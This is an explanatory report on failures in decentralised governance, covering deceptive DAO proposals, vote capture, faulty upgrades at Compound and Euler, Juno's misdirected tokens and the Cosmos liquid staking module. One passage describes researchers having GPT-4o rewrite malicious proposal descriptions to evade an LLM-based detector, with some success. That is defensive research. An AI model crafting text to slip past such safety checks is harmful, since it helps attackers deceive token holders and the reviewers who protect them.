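The first row corresponds to the "over 60%" in the paper's summary, and the remaining third or so corresponds to its "34%" of proposals that describe some action. Just under 30% of that third are fully described. The often-quoted 90% covers every row except the last. The four rows add up to 463 more than the total, so the check apparently counted some proposals twice.

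The choice of sample matters more than this small error, because much of what the study measured is the design of particular websites. Ma and colleagues collected about 122,000 proposals but left out 97,156 from XDAO, a platform that has no field for a description. If they had kept those, about 93% of proposals would have lacked a description of the code. If they had left out Aragon as well as XDAO, the figure would have been about 21%, because Aragon supplied most of the proposals in the first row.

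The researchers also ran their check on proposals from 13 known attacks, and it flagged every one. This is weak evidence that the check can detect attacks, because it also finds fault with 90% of ordinary proposals and would flag about 12 of any 13. The results do show that incomplete descriptions are so common that an attacker's would hardly stand out.

Cai and colleagues tried to separate deception from carelessness. They found 358 active DAOs on Ethereum, which had executed 10,190 proposals. Their software flagged 671 proposals whose descriptions apparently didn't match their code. The researchers reviewed these by hand, confirming 544 mismatches and leaving 127 undecided. They judged 69 of the confirmed cases malicious, about one in 150 of all executed proposals. In the other 475, the description differed materially from the code, but no theft or takeover followed.

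One malicious proposal at Pepe Cash, a small token project, used wording copied from an earlier, legitimate one. According to its description, about 4 trillion tokens would go to a named marketing wallet, but the code sent 12.6 trillion to a wallet that the proposer controlled. At another project, Aggregated Finance, voters approved a proposal whose entire description was the letter "a" and whose code transferred 90 ether.

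Many of the 475 careless proposals came from administrators who treated the voting system as a log of their changes. Some had text that looked like a test, and others were described as an "update" with no mention that they would move money or change who had control. Cai and colleagues argue that such proposals do harm even when the code is sound, because voters get used to approving vague text on trust.

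Both counts are uncertain. The researchers had no direct evidence of most proposers' intentions. They classed a proposal as malicious if it concealed a high-risk action, such as a transfer or a change of ownership, and its description actively obscured or contradicted that action. The one-letter description at Aggregated Finance does not obviously meet the second condition. The projects confirmed only nine of the 69 cases.

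The total number of mismatches may also be too low. To test their software, Cai and colleagues had two experts label a separate set of 3,864 executed proposals, and the experts labeled 893 (23%) as mismatched. The larger scan confirmed mismatches in only about 5% of proposals. Both sets consist of executed proposals from Ethereum DAOs, so the large gap suggests that the scan missed many cases or that the experts applied a stricter standard.

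### Asking a language model for evidence

Tally sometimes shows voters a simulated result of a proposal, but the proposer supplies that result, so it offers little protection against a dishonest proposer. Cai and colleagues built software that runs its own simulation. It first analyzes a DAO's past transactions to identify which functions the DAO uses, how long each stage of a vote lasts and which addresses have voted. Then it makes a private copy of Ethereum as it stood just after someone submitted the proposal. On this copy it casts votes in the names of past voters, moves the clock past the end of the vote and any timelock, and executes the payload.

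The simulation lists everything a proposal would change or move. It worked for 9,098 of the 10,190 proposals. It can run before the real vote, so holders can get a warning while they still have time to object.

Next, a language model receives the description and the list of actions, and must quote the words in the description that justify each action. If a proposal promises to pay a designer 5,000 tokens, but the simulation shows both that payment and a new owner for the treasury, the model can quote text for the payment but not for the new owner, so the software flags the proposal. For transfers, upgrades and changes of control, the quoted words must also name a specific address, amount or operation, so a general promise to "update" something is not enough.

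On the 3,864 labeled proposals, the software flagged 98.3% of the mismatched ones (its recall), and 81.7% of the proposals it flagged were mismatched (its precision). At those rates it would miss about 15 of the 893 mismatched proposals and raise about 200 false alarms, mostly on honest proposals with vague descriptions. A missed theft may be impossible to reverse, whereas a false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time, since the researchers intend the software to pick out proposals for a person to review.

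The wording of the question made a large difference. In a smaller test on 144 proposals, the researchers only asked the model GPT-4o whether the code contained malicious or hidden behavior that the description did not mention, and it caught 46.6% of the mismatched proposals. When they asked it for evidence of each action, it caught 83.0%, and with the stricter rule for risky actions it caught all of them. The researchers also used these 144 proposals to choose their design, so the larger test is a better guide to the software's accuracy.

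Newer models did not reliably do better with the plain question. Recall with that question ranged from 35.1% to 78.8% across eight models, and Claude Fable 5, one of the newest tested, scored lowest. The same model reached 85.7% when asked for evidence of each action. A token holder who pastes a proposal into a chatbot and asks whether it is safe may therefore get a much weaker check than today's models can provide.

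An attacker can also tailor a description to evade the software. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite malicious descriptions to escape detection. Most attempts failed, even when GPT-4o had exact details of how the software worked, but a substantial minority succeeded. A more capable model might succeed more often.

More basically, the simulation shows only what a payload would do at the time of submission. At Tornado Cash, it would have run the original code, which the attacker later replaced. At Beanstalk, the address in proposal 18 would have been empty, which a reviewer might have noticed. The software would probably have reported no theft in either case. Running the simulation again just before execution would help only if the attacker had already put the malicious code in place.

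Replaceable code needs a separate check, and the one Ma and colleagues ran flagged the Tornado Cash proposal. They found that other proposals called 140 contracts whose creation involved the method that makes replacement possible, but none that its creator could destroy and replace. They also found one DAO whose developer could destroy and replace the voting contract. About 1% of the contracts that proposals called had no published source code, which leaves a reviewer in much the same position as Beanstalk's founders.

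### Misled voters and captured votes

Better descriptions would help only where a bad proposal passes because of its description. Cai and colleagues judged a mismatch between description and code to be central in 26 of 33 documented attacks on DAOs since 2016, which together cost about $201 million. They cite an earlier survey by Feichtinger and colleagues for the list of attacks, but that survey's analysis suggests a smaller role for misleading descriptions. In 14 of its 28 incidents, the attacker bought, borrowed or already held a large number of tokens. Only nine exploited websites or human behavior, and those nine include faulty voting pages and floods of junk proposals as well as misleading descriptions.

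The two counts can both be right if "central" means only that the description and the code differed. An attacker with enough votes to win does not need an honest description, or any description. In eight of the 13 attacks that Ma and colleagues examined, the proposal's text did not describe the code, but several of those attackers had acquired the votes they needed. The financial total has the same problem. If it includes Beanstalk, as its size suggests, about nine tenths of the losses came from an attack decided by borrowed votes.

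In a captured vote, honest holders may understand the proposal and still lose. This nearly happened in November 2023 at Indexed Finance, an investment project that its community had largely abandoned. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, an attacker spent ten hours buying the project's tokens and then proposed to take control of its remaining assets. One of the founders publicly asked holders to vote against the proposal, and they narrowly defeated it. Days later, a second attacker bought more tokens than the first, and the opposition no longer had enough votes.

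The community's one remaining defense was its own proposal to put the assets permanently out of everyone's reach, and voting on it had begun before the second attacker bought any tokens. Neither side wanted that outcome, so they negotiated, and the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. The holders needed more votes or someone with the power to refuse the attacker's code. A more accurate description would not have helped, because everyone involved already knew what the code would do.

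Some attackers buy votes and rely on other token holders not paying attention. In 2023 an attacker bought a large stake in Synthetify, an inactive project on the Solana blockchain, and submitted more than 20 pointless proposals over two months to see whether anyone would react. Nobody else voted on any of them. The attacker then hid a theft in another proposal, which was public for the full seven-day voting period and passed without opposition. The project lost about $230,000. Software could have flagged the mismatch between the proposal's description and its code within minutes, but the warning would have helped only if someone was still monitoring the project.

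## Compound and Euler: faulty upgrades approved in good faith

Token holders at Compound, and at a smaller Ethereum lending project called Euler, each approved a faulty upgrade that known developers had written for a legitimate purpose. Compound's upgrade began overpaying some users within hours of taking effect in September 2021. The fault in Euler's upgrade went unnoticed for eight months, until a thief used it in March 2023 to take about $197 million.

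### A change to Compound's rewards

Compound rewards people with COMP for lending and borrowing. Until September 2021 it applied the same reward rate to lenders and borrowers in each market, which unintentionally let some borrowers profit just by having a loan. In the market for wrapped bitcoin, for example, the reward for borrowing was worth more than the interest. Compound's grants program listed $100,000 for a system with separate rates, according to *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) in the project's newsletter, Compound Digest.

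The developer Tyler Loewen built the new system and put it to a vote as Proposal 62. The description voters saw, Loewen's *Split COMP rewards distribution and bug fixes* (2021), explains the problem, the solution and three smaller bugs the upgrade would also fix. Loewen credited four other community developers with writing some of the code or diagnosing bugs, and Compound Labs, the company that first built Compound, with reviewing the work. The new code had run for nearly a month on Ropsten, a test version of Ethereum. Loewen credited no outside auditor, although Compound had paid OpenZeppelin (2020) to audit the original reward system.

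Holders approved Proposal 62 by 729,781 votes to zero. The votes represented about 7.3% of all COMP, close to the project's average turnout, and the upgrade took effect on September 29.

### One missing character in two places

For each market, Compound's contract keeps a running total of how much COMP each unit lent or borrowed has earned. The total starts at 1, which the contract stores as a 1 followed by 36 zeros. For each user, the contract also records the total at the time it last calculated their reward. The user's new reward is the difference between the current and recorded totals, multiplied by the number of units they have lent or borrowed.

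Some people had borrowed before their market had a running total, so the contract had recorded a 0 for them. The new code should have replaced that 0 with a 1 whenever the market's total was 1 or more, but it did so only when the total was more than 1. Rekt, a news site about cryptocurrency losses, credits Kurt Barry with tracing the fault to two places where the code used ">" instead of ">=".

The mistake had no effect in most markets, because rewards had already pushed the total above 1. Six markets paid no rewards. Their totals were 0 before the upgrade, so the difference was 0 and nobody earned anything. One of the upgrade's bug fixes set these totals to exactly 1, the only value at which the faulty comparison mattered.

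In the following invented example, a user in each kind of market borrowed 1,000 units before the market had a running total:

| Market | Running total | User's record after the check | COMP the code pays | COMP the user has earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays rewards | 1.002 | 1 | 1,000 × 0.002 = 2 | 2 |
| Pays no rewards | 1 | 0 | 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 | 0 |

At about $300 per COMP, the second user can claim $300,000 for nothing.

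The developers had tested the upgrade at some length. According to the code history in GitHub's *Split Test Case*, one test confirmed that the upgrade gave markets without a total the correct starting value. That step worked as intended but set up the overpayment. The trial on Ropsten could have exposed the fault only if someone had borrowed from an unrewarded market before the upgrade and claimed COMP afterward. They added a test of accounts claiming COMP across the upgrade only after the losses.

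### Nine days until the repair

On the first night, users claimed about 168,000 COMP, worth around $50 million, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021). Robert Leshner, the founder of Compound Labs, said that nobody could simply switch the rewards off and that any change had to go through the seven-day governance process. He put the worst case at 280,000 COMP, all that the contract paying the rewards had held.

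That limit did not last, because the contract kept receiving COMP from a larger reserve. Rekt's *Compound Errors* reports that about $68 million more became available to claim while holders waited for a repair.

Within hours of the discovery, a developer known as Arr00, who had written some of the upgrade's early code, submitted Proposal 63 to switch off rewards temporarily. Holders approved it by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221, but Arr00 canceled it on October 6. Other applications claimed COMP automatically for their users, and those transactions would have failed with rewards switched off. The Tally Newsletter reported that some holders had opposed the proposal for this reason because they considered uninterrupted service more important than the COMP still at risk.

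Proposal 64, also by Loewen, withheld COMP only from people who had used the six affected markets. It passed by 1,037,107 votes to zero and took effect on October 8. The votes came from 27 main addresses, including those of Leshner and the venture capital firms a16z and Pantera Capital, according to *Compound unanimously passes proposal to repair bug* (2021). Most of the people who wrote Proposal 64 had also worked on the faulty upgrade, so holders who could not read code had to trust them again, this time under pressure.

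### What the loss figures count

Published figures for the loss range from about $60 million to almost $150 million. Most of the variation comes from what each figure includes:

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 168,000 COMP, about $50 million | Claims on the first night |
| 280,000 COMP, about $80 million | Everything in the paying contract when the upgrade took effect |
| 480,000–493,000 COMP, about $140–148 million | Everything ever at risk, including COMP that arrived later |
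| About 363,000 COMP, about $109 million | Everything users wrongly claimed |
| 163,000 COMP, about $50 million | Claims that users returned |
| 130,000 COMP, about $40 million | COMP at risk that nobody took |
| About 200,000 COMP, about $60 million | Claims that users kept |

The last three amounts, from Compound Digest, add up to 493,000 COMP, close to the Tally Newsletter's estimate of about 480,000 at risk. Returned and unreturned claims total 363,000 COMP, which probably explains the headline of Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* (2021). The best figure for the lasting loss is 200,000 COMP, or about $60 million. The loss would have been much higher if users had not voluntarily returned almost half of what they had claimed.

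No depositor lost money. The extra COMP diluted existing holders' shares, so the cost fell on the people entitled to vote on the upgrade. They approved it unanimously even though they had a direct financial interest in getting it right.

### Three audits and a frozen market

Compound responded by hiring OpenZeppelin, which audited the project's main code from January 24 to March 4, 2022 (OpenZeppelin, 2022). That August, holders approved another faulty upgrade, though three firms had audited this one.

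Proposal 117 replaced the oracle that supplied Compound with prices. ForkLog reported that GFX Labs submitted the proposal on behalf of Chainlink, a supplier of price data. To find an asset's price, the new oracle first called a function in that asset's market to identify the token the market held. Compound's ether market has no such function, because ether is Ethereum's own currency, not a token with its own contract. The call failed, and so did every transaction that needed the price of ether. The upgrade had effectively frozen the market, according to CoinDesk's *Market for Compound Ether Token ‘Frozen’ After Code Bug Kills Price Feed* (2022).

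Compound said funds were not at immediate risk, and users could still add collateral. But people who wanted to withdraw ether had to wait a week while holders voted to restore the old oracle.

The auditors were Dedaub, ABDK and OpenZeppelin. Rekt found that their latest report was dated April 1, 2022, and that developers last changed the contract 26 days later. The reports therefore did not cover the final version. The late change may not have caused the failure, since the auditors may have missed the fault in the version they read. In The Defiant's *Compound ETH Market Frozen Due to Upgrade Bug*, an unnamed person familiar with the matter blamed both insufficient testing and the auditors.

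The code for the new oracle and the old ether market could each look correct when read separately. A simulation that only executed the payload would also have looked normal, because the oracle replacement itself worked. A tester could find the problem only by querying the new oracle for the price of ether.

### Euler's donation function

Euler launched in December 2021 with more protection than most projects of its kind. It had paid for several audits, arranged $10 million of insurance and offered up to $1 million to anyone who reported a critical bug. The bounty soon led to a report that an attacker could manipulate an internal exchange rate in a newly opened market with no deposits and steal the first deposit. All the earlier auditors had missed this, according to a co-founder's account in Euler's *War & Peace*.

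The developers wrote a fix for markets that opened later, but it did not work for some existing ones. To correct the exchange rate in those markets, they added a function, `donateToReserves`, that let users donate part of their deposit to the project's reserves. The function became part of eIP-14, a package of upgrades that also introduced Chainlink's price feeds.

On Euler, a deposit also served as collateral for its owner's loans, so any function that reduces a deposit should check that the remaining collateral still covers the owner's debt. Verma points out in *Euler Finance Exploit Analysis* that ordinary transfers included this check but the donation function did not. Someone with $120 of collateral and $100 of debt could give away $40, leaving only $80 to support the debt.

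An ordinary user would have no reason to do this. But Euler, like other lending projects, let outsiders take over unsafe loans and receive the borrower's collateral at a discount. The discount was large for loans in very bad condition, according to BlockSec's *Euler Finance Incident* (2024). The attacker used one account to make a loan unsafe and another to take it over. The discount was worth more than the donation, and Euler's other depositors bore the loss.

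The developers had sent the change to an outside auditor, Sherlock, which also insured Euler. Sherlock therefore had a strong financial reason to be careful, but it approved the code without noticing the missing check. After the theft, it accepted responsibility and agreed to pay a $4.5 million claim, according to The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023). That was about 2% of what the attacker took.

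### The vote and the eight months after it

Euler's token holders had barely begun voting when they considered eIP-14. Boardroom's *Euler Finance Formalizes Governance Processes* dates their first vote to late June 2022, and the upgrade was in use by July. They voted on a website, so someone still had to install the approved code.

In other votes that summer, holders cast about 64,000 EUL, Euler's governance token, on the treasury in early July (Euler, 2022) and 16,790 EUL on Euler's *eIP 18* in September. Both results far exceeded the quorum of 1,000 EUL. Every vote on *eIP 18*, which extended the use of the new price feeds, was in favor. In February 2023, two delegates, Bobbay_StableLab and Matt_StableNode (2023), wrote in *eIP 50* that the quorum was useless because a few voters could reach it by themselves.

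By then the faulty function had been publicly visible for about seven months. Euler said after the theft that the vulnerability had remained on the blockchain for eight months despite the $1 million bounty, CoinGeek reported. The reward was large for a bounty but only about 0.5% of what a thief could take. Euler's published terms capped payment for a critical bug at 10% of the potential damage or $1 million, whichever was lower.

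On March 13, 2023, the attacker took about $197 million. Deposits fell from $264 million to $10 million, according to Rekt's *Euler Finance*, and other projects with money in Euler also lost funds. After three weeks of negotiation, the attacker had returned all the recoverable funds. They were worth about $240 million, more than at the time of the theft, because most of the money was in ether, whose price had risen. A small part was never returned, including 100 ether that the attacker had sent to Tornado Cash. A similar fault would usually cost depositors far more.

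### What an audit covers

Six firms had audited Euler before the theft, but one of them, Omniscia, said the donation function was outside the scope of every audit it had conducted, CryptoPotato reported. Omniscia had audited the price feeds that came in the same package, so a token holder who saw its name beside eIP-14 could easily have assumed that it had reviewed everything.

An audit covers a particular version of particular files, and the auditors may not have read the other code that those files will affect. Before relying on an audit, voters need to know at least whether the auditors read the version being voted on. A lay voter can check this by comparing two version numbers, if the project publishes them. At Compound, this comparison would have shown that the code for Proposal 117 had changed since its last audit.

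Additional audits help most when the auditors make different mistakes. If each audit misses 30% of serious faults, three independent audits would all miss the same fault only 2.7% of the time. But auditors who receive the same files and explanation of what the code should do are likely to overlook some of the same things. Compound's three auditors all missed the problem with the ether market, unless the developers introduced it after the audits.

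These failures do not show how often audits fail, because when an auditor finds a fault before launch, the developers fix it and there is no incident to report. Euler's founders concluded that they needed more review. For the project's second version, they commissioned 45 audits from 13 firms, which cost millions of dollars, according to DL News' *How Euler overcame ‘fragilities’ and came back from a $200m hack* (2025).

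### Old records and new code

Both harmful changes were part of repairs to existing markets. Compound's developers had to give old markets a starting total, and Euler's had to correct an exchange rate in old markets. Code that works for a new market can malfunction when it processes records from before the upgrade, and a test that starts from a blank system may never create such records.

The Compound fault appeared at once because users triggered it just by claiming their usual rewards. A way to stop payments immediately would have prevented most of the loss. The Euler fault took much longer to appear because someone had to donate their own collateral while in debt, which nobody did by accident. Even a timelock of several months could have expired before anyone saw a problem.

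### What a voter could have seen

Proposal 62's payload consisted of two instructions that replaced one contract's code with another's. The instructions matched the proposal's description, which was unusually thorough. Comparing them with the description would not have revealed the error, because it was in the new code.

A voter with no programming skill could still have noticed that the proposal named no outside auditor for a large change to a contract holding about $80 million. The description also warned that the way the old code set starting values had "caused many problems", which suggested that this part needed particular care. The voter could have asked for an independent audit before approving the upgrade. An audit might have missed the error, but asking for one would have been a sensible use of the vote.

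The same rule would have led a voter to approve Euler's upgrade, which had an audit from a firm with its own money at stake. If a holder had asked why anyone would want to donate to the reserves, the developers could have reassured them truthfully that the function would help fix a known bug. Even a programmer who read only that function could have missed the fault, because the code did what the function's name described. Veridise suggests listing every function that changes a user's balance and asking whether each one checks that the user can still cover their debts. Hacken's *Euler Finance Hack* adds that nobody had tested what happened when a user donated after borrowing. Both the review and the test require a specialist who knows the whole system.

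Compound's votes from this period suggest that holders paid more attention to questions they could judge. They unanimously approved both the faulty Proposal 62 and the repair in Proposal 64. Proposal 63, a choice between stopping losses and keeping other applications running, drew the only substantial opposition. Two days before the reward upgrade took effect, holders also approved a grant to Gauntlet, a company that manages financial risk, in a vote that attracted about twice as many tokens. Four votes are too few to establish a pattern, and the grant may simply have interested larger holders.

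### Whether higher turnout would have helped

More voters would have helped only if one of them had found the fault and warned the others. If one voter in 1,000 would read an upgrade's code closely enough to find such a fault, the chance that at least one of Compound's average of 72 voters would find it is about 7%. Doubling the number of voters raises it to 13%. Hiring one reviewer who catches half of such faults would raise it much more.

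Euler is stronger evidence than this invented example. For eight months, anyone could have earned up to $1 million by reporting the flaw, whether or not they owned EUL. No honest reader reported it in time, so a few hundred more voters looking at the proposal for a week would probably have missed it too. The flaw could be found, however. A 20-year-old who claimed to be the attacker told DL News that he had reviewed about 20 projects before choosing Euler.

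Experts identified the cause of each failure quickly once money started to move. By then they knew something was wrong and which transactions to examine. A reviewer working before the vote has to search the whole upgrade without knowing whether it contains a fault.

Few holders would gain enough from a review of an upgrade to pay for one alone. If one upgrade in 20 contained a fault as costly as Proposal 62's, a review that caught every fault would save all holders together about $3 million per upgrade on average, and someone with 1% of all COMP about $30,000. A later Compound proposal shared the cost of reviews among all holders, budgeting $4 million for a year of OpenZeppelin's services from the third quarter of 2025.

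## Juno and Cosmos Hub: upgrades approved on trust in their authors

Finding the faults at Compound and Euler took specialists. Juno, a blockchain, sent tokens worth about $36 million to an unreachable address in May 2022 because of a mistake that anyone could have found by comparing two strings of characters. In 2023, voters on the Cosmos Hub approved a module whose first programmers apparently worked for North Korea, which nobody could have learned by reading the code. In both cases, the voters and the validators who installed the software trusted the developers to have done their job.

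### Juno's vote to confiscate tokens

Juno is built with the same software toolkit as the Cosmos Hub. When Juno launched, its developers gave JUNO tokens to people who had staked ATOM, the Hub's token. They limited each recipient to 50,000 JUNO and excluded exchanges. Soon afterward, someone moved the contents of many wallets into one, which came to hold about three million JUNO. The owner, known as CCN, turned out to be a business that managed assets for clients.

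In March 2022, holders voted in Proposal 16 on whether the community wanted to take back all but 50,000 of these tokens. According to Blockworks' *Juno's DAO Votes To Confiscate $35M in Tokens From Whale*, about 40% signaled support. That was enough to pass, since abstentions count toward the quorum but not for or against. CCN then offered to split the tokens equally with the community, and later to distribute them to its clients after identity checks. Voters rejected both offers.

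Proposal 20, open from April 24 to 29, combined a policy question with a technical one. Holders cast a single vote on whether CCN had been ineligible for the tokens and should lose them, and on whether validators should install version 4.0.0 of Juno's software, which would move the tokens. The voting record of Juno's *Unity Proposal* (2022) shows 71.23% in favor, 17.43% against and most of the rest abstaining. Holders did not vote separately on the upgrade, so anyone who favored the confiscation but doubted the code could reject the code only by voting against both.

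### An address nobody checked

The tokens were supposed to go to Unity, a smart contract controlled by the community. According to Crypto News Australia's *Typo Sees $36 Million in Seized Whale JUNO Tokens Sent to Wrong*, Juno developer Andrea Di Michele sent the contract's address to the programmers writing the upgrade and pasted a transaction hash just below it. A transaction hash is a string of characters that identifies a past transaction, and it can look like an address at a glance. A programmer copied the hash by mistake, and when the upgrade took effect on May 4, it sent the tokens where neither the developers nor the community could reach them.

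The proposal's text included CCN's address but not Unity's, so holders could not check the destination from the proposal alone. A validator could have found the destination address in the upgrade's code and compared it with the Unity contract's address, which requires only enough familiarity with code to find the right line. The developers could have let everyone make this comparison by printing the destination address in the proposal. They could also have tested the upgrade on a copy of the blockchain and checked whether Unity's balance rose by three million.

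Each of Juno's more than 120 validators had to choose to install the new version, so each had a chance to stop it, but none caught the mistake. Di Michele told CNET that this failure was even more painful than the human error itself (*A Typo Sent $36 Million of Crypto Into the Ether*, 2022). Daniel Hwang, who helps run one of the validators, said they should have checked "the code we're executing and running" (quoted in Web3 Is Going Just Great, *Juno accidentally transfers $36 million in seized funds to inaccessible wallet address*).

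The tokens were recoverable because Juno's validators could agree to change the ledger itself. Proposal 21, another upgrade, would move the tokens to Unity and received 97.55% support, according to Safeheron's *Juno Unexpectedly Transferred $36 Million in Cryptocurrency to Wrong Wallet Address*. Compound's holders couldn't do this because they control a project on Ethereum but not Ethereum's ledger.

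### Why more validators can mean less checking

If each of 120 validators had independently had a one in 20 chance of checking the address, the chance that at least one would check it would have been 99.8%. Either each validator's real chance was far lower, or the validators all made the same assumption, such as that somebody else had already checked.

Like small token holders, validators have reason to leave the checking to others, which game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that checking an upgrade costs a validator $100 of staff time, and that an upgrade nobody checks costs every validator $1,000 on average. A validator saves $100 by doing nothing if it is sure that someone else will check, but it should check if it is sure that nobody else will.

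If all validators reason this way and cannot coordinate, the stable outcome is for each to check just often enough that the others gain nothing by changing their behavior. This happens when each sees a 10% chance that nobody else will check, because 10% of $1,000 equals the $100 cost:

| Validators | Chance that each one checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 120 | about 2% | about 10% |

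In this example, an unchecked upgrade is about ten times as likely with 120 validators as with two. Real validators differ in size, and they can talk to each other, so they could easily assign two validators to check each upgrade and publish what they find. Named reviewers could not assume that someone else would do the check.

Many token holders were relying on a validator that was itself relying on the developers. According to Cosmos' documentation, people who stake tokens with a validator inherit its vote if they do not cast their own. Juno's turnout on Proposal 20 was 91%, compared with Compound's 7.7%, but inherited votes can make turnout high even when few holders have thought about the question.

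### The liquid staking module

People who stake ATOM on the Cosmos Hub must wait 21 days to withdraw it. Liquid staking gives them a token that represents their stake, which they can sell or use as collateral in the meantime. The liquid staking module lets them convert existing stake into such tokens immediately. It limits liquid staking to 25% of all staked ATOM to prevent the companies offering the service from gaining control of the blockchain.

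Iqlusion, a company led by the developer Zaki Manian, built the module with two freelancers who called themselves Jun Kai and Sarawut Sanit. The dates below come mainly from Rekt's *Infiltrating Cosmos* and the Hub's voting records:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2021 | Iqlusion and the two freelancers begin work |
| July 2022 | The security firm Oak Security completes an audit |
| December 2022 | The freelancers contribute their last code |
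| March 2023 | The FBI contacts Manian |
| April 2023 | Stride, a liquid staking company, begins work on the module |
| April 19 to May 3, 2023 | Proposal 790, a nonbinding vote on the idea, passes with 87.20% in favor |
| August 25 to September 8, 2023 | Proposal 821, the upgrade containing the module, passes with 99.79% in favor |
| October 2024 | Manian and the news site CoinDesk disclose the freelancers' links to North Korea |

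Manian never met the freelancers, who said they lived in Singapore and had worked on another open-source project. In CoinDesk's *How North Korea Infiltrated the Crypto Industry* (2024), he recalled talking to them almost every day for a year and being pleased with their work. An FBI agent later asked him about payments from Iqlusion that appeared to have ended up in suspected North Korean wallets.

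The FBI never confirmed to Manian that the two were North Korean agents. The best public evidence that they were is the payments CoinDesk traced. Both freelancers sent earnings to people under US sanctions for handling North Korean money. Kai alone sent nearly $8 million, less than $50,000 of which came from Iqlusion. Before May 2023, no government had published the receiving addresses of the person Kai paid, so Manian could not have found that link when he hired Kai.

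CoinDesk says the FBI's email came two years after the freelancers finished, which conflicts with their last contribution being in December 2022. The date matters because Manian would have had nothing to disclose before the votes if the email had come later. But Manian has said he learned of the North Korean links in March 2023, and he had a direct interest in naming a later date.

### What voters read about authors and audits

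In April 2023, supporters of the module presented it on the Hub's forum in *Add Liquid Staking Module to the Cosmos Hub*, which credits Iqlusion with developing the code and does not name the freelancers. When a reader asked how long the work would take, the answer was "The module is finished." Another reader asked whether anyone had independently audited the code, and requested any reports.

Proposal 790, in Cosmos Hub's *Liquid staking module* (2023), called the module a "safe, regulated path" to using staked ATOM more efficiently. It covered the policy in detail, including the 25% limit, and said that a separate vote on the software would follow.

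Cosmos Hub's *v12 Software Upgrade* (2023), the text of Proposal 821, lists several kinds of tests, adds that a group called Hypha had tested the release independently, and warns that bugs remained possible. It does not mention who wrote the module or whether anyone had audited it. Oak's audit had found critical vulnerabilities, according to ForkLog, so the text gave voters neither the reassurance of an audit nor the warning in its results. The text was incomplete but, unlike the descriptions that attackers have used to hide a theft, not evidently false.

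*Security Audits*, which Cosmos Labs last updated in April 2026, lists only one audit of the Hub, Oak's. It omits at least one later review of the module, so it could also have missed another audit done before the vote. Even so, a voter who looked for an audit in August 2023 would at best have found one that was a year old and predated Stride's work.

### A setting the proposers had missed

At least one outsider did read the code. During the vote, Cosmic_Validator pointed out in the forum thread *Gaia v12 Upgrade* (2023) that nobody debating Proposal 790 had discussed one of the module's limits, which allowed only half of any one validator's stake to be liquid. Cosmic_Validator argued that this would hurt small validators, which might hit the limit quickly and lose customers to larger ones.

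The people proposing the upgrade replied that they had not realized the module's developers had added this setting. They had posted the proposal on the forum only a day before the vote began, skipping the usual two weeks of discussion, because the module had already gone through months of debate and about six weeks of code review. They invited anyone who wanted changes to vote no, and offered to resubmit.

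A developer of the module explained that the limit protected users from a validator that attracted liquid stake and then deliberately incurred penalties, which the users would have to pay. The developer thought such an attack unlikely and recommended effectively removing the limit by raising it to 100%. The upgrade passed almost unanimously soon after this discussion.

The episode is some evidence for open review, since an outside reader caught something the proposers had missed. It also shows that the proposers' confidence was a poor check on the module's contents. The developers had written this setting in plain view, with a comment explaining it, and a deliberately hidden flaw would have been much harder to notice.

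Opposition fell from about 8.8 million ATOM in Proposal 790, the vote on the idea, to about 150,000 in Proposal 821, the vote on the code. Opponents may have regarded the matter as settled. If so, the vote on the idea helped approve code that voters had not yet seen. Informal Systems, the company that maintained the Hub's software, later described the module as something the community had requested in Proposal 790. One forum participant complained that the Hub seemed to be only for people who could "dig deep and understand the code".

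### The accusations and the replies

On October 15, 2024, Cosmos co-founder Jae Kwon accused Iqlusion and Manian of "gross negligence". Kwon said the two freelancers had written most of the module, and that Manian had hidden their background since March 2023 while telling the community the module was ready, according to The Block's *Cosmos cofounder blames Iqlusion's Zaki Manian for North Korea-linked security risks* (2024). Kwon also said the same freelancers had fixed the faults Oak found, according to Dolor's *Cosmos Developer Releases 'Urgent Warning' About ATOM Liquid Staking Model* (2024).

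Kwon relied on an analysis by his company, All in Bits. Its specialists warned that a flaw in the module could endanger all staked ATOM because the module changed the Hub's core staking code. They called for an immediate security review and full disclosure of the North Korean workers' role. They also called for the Interchain Foundation, which had commissioned the Oak audit, to blacklist those responsible.

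Manian said he had hired the freelancers unwittingly and had rewritten the code with Stride. He also told CoinDesk that the US Treasury had opened an inquiry into Iqlusion and closed it without a penalty. Informal Systems' *LSM removal and replacement* gave some support to the claim of a rewrite. It said that large parts of the module seemed to have been rewritten after the North Korean developers' work, though Informal Systems still had concerns about keeping the module.

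The public code history records which account changed each line, so it could help settle how much of the freelancers' work remained. But even a complete rewrite would not answer the complaint about disclosure, because the people responsible for security needed to know the module's history to decide how closely to examine the rewrite. In the forum thread *Formally ask ICF if Zaki Manian disclosed the north Korean origins*, a participant who said they were running the Hub's security at the time wrote that Manian had not told them.

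### What the later audits found

No deliberate backdoor has come to light. The security firm Zellic reviewed the module from November 12 to 20, 2024. *Cosmos SDK Liquid Stake Module* (Kim and Han, 2024) reports one high-severity problem, one low-severity problem and no critical ones. Jacob Gadikian, a developer who campaigned to remove the module, called its history a supply-chain attack, but his remarks quoted in ForkLog concern who wrote the code and do not identify a malicious function.

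Zellic's result is reassuring about the version it examined, a release from the Hub's later software line rather than the version voters approved in 2023. Informal Systems had helped fix a security issue in the module earlier in 2024. Auditors usually cannot tell whether a flaw is deliberate, so a backdoor that looked like an ordinary bug could have been found and fixed without anyone realizing what it was.

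Gadikian argued that no audit would be enough and that the Hub should remove the code. The Atom Accelerator, which funds work on the Hub, replied in *Remove the liquidity staking module from the cosmos hub* that a sudden shutdown would do more harm than good because many applications depended on the module. Informal Systems found that only about 5,000 of the roughly 8 million ATOM in liquid staking were held in the module's own tokens. This low figure is consistent with many applications depending on the module, since most users held its tokens only briefly while moving their stake to a liquid staking company.

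A 2025 upgrade turned the module into x/liquid, a refactored and audited version, according to *Gaia v24.0.0 Software Upgrade*. Cosmos' documentation shows that x/liquid still issues the same kind of token. Refactoring usually means reorganizing existing code, so some of the freelancers' code may remain. In June 2025, voters approved a further upgrade that returned the Hub to the standard version of its software toolkit, with 99.97% in favor, according to Cosmos Hub's *Gaia v25.0.0 Upgrade* (2025).

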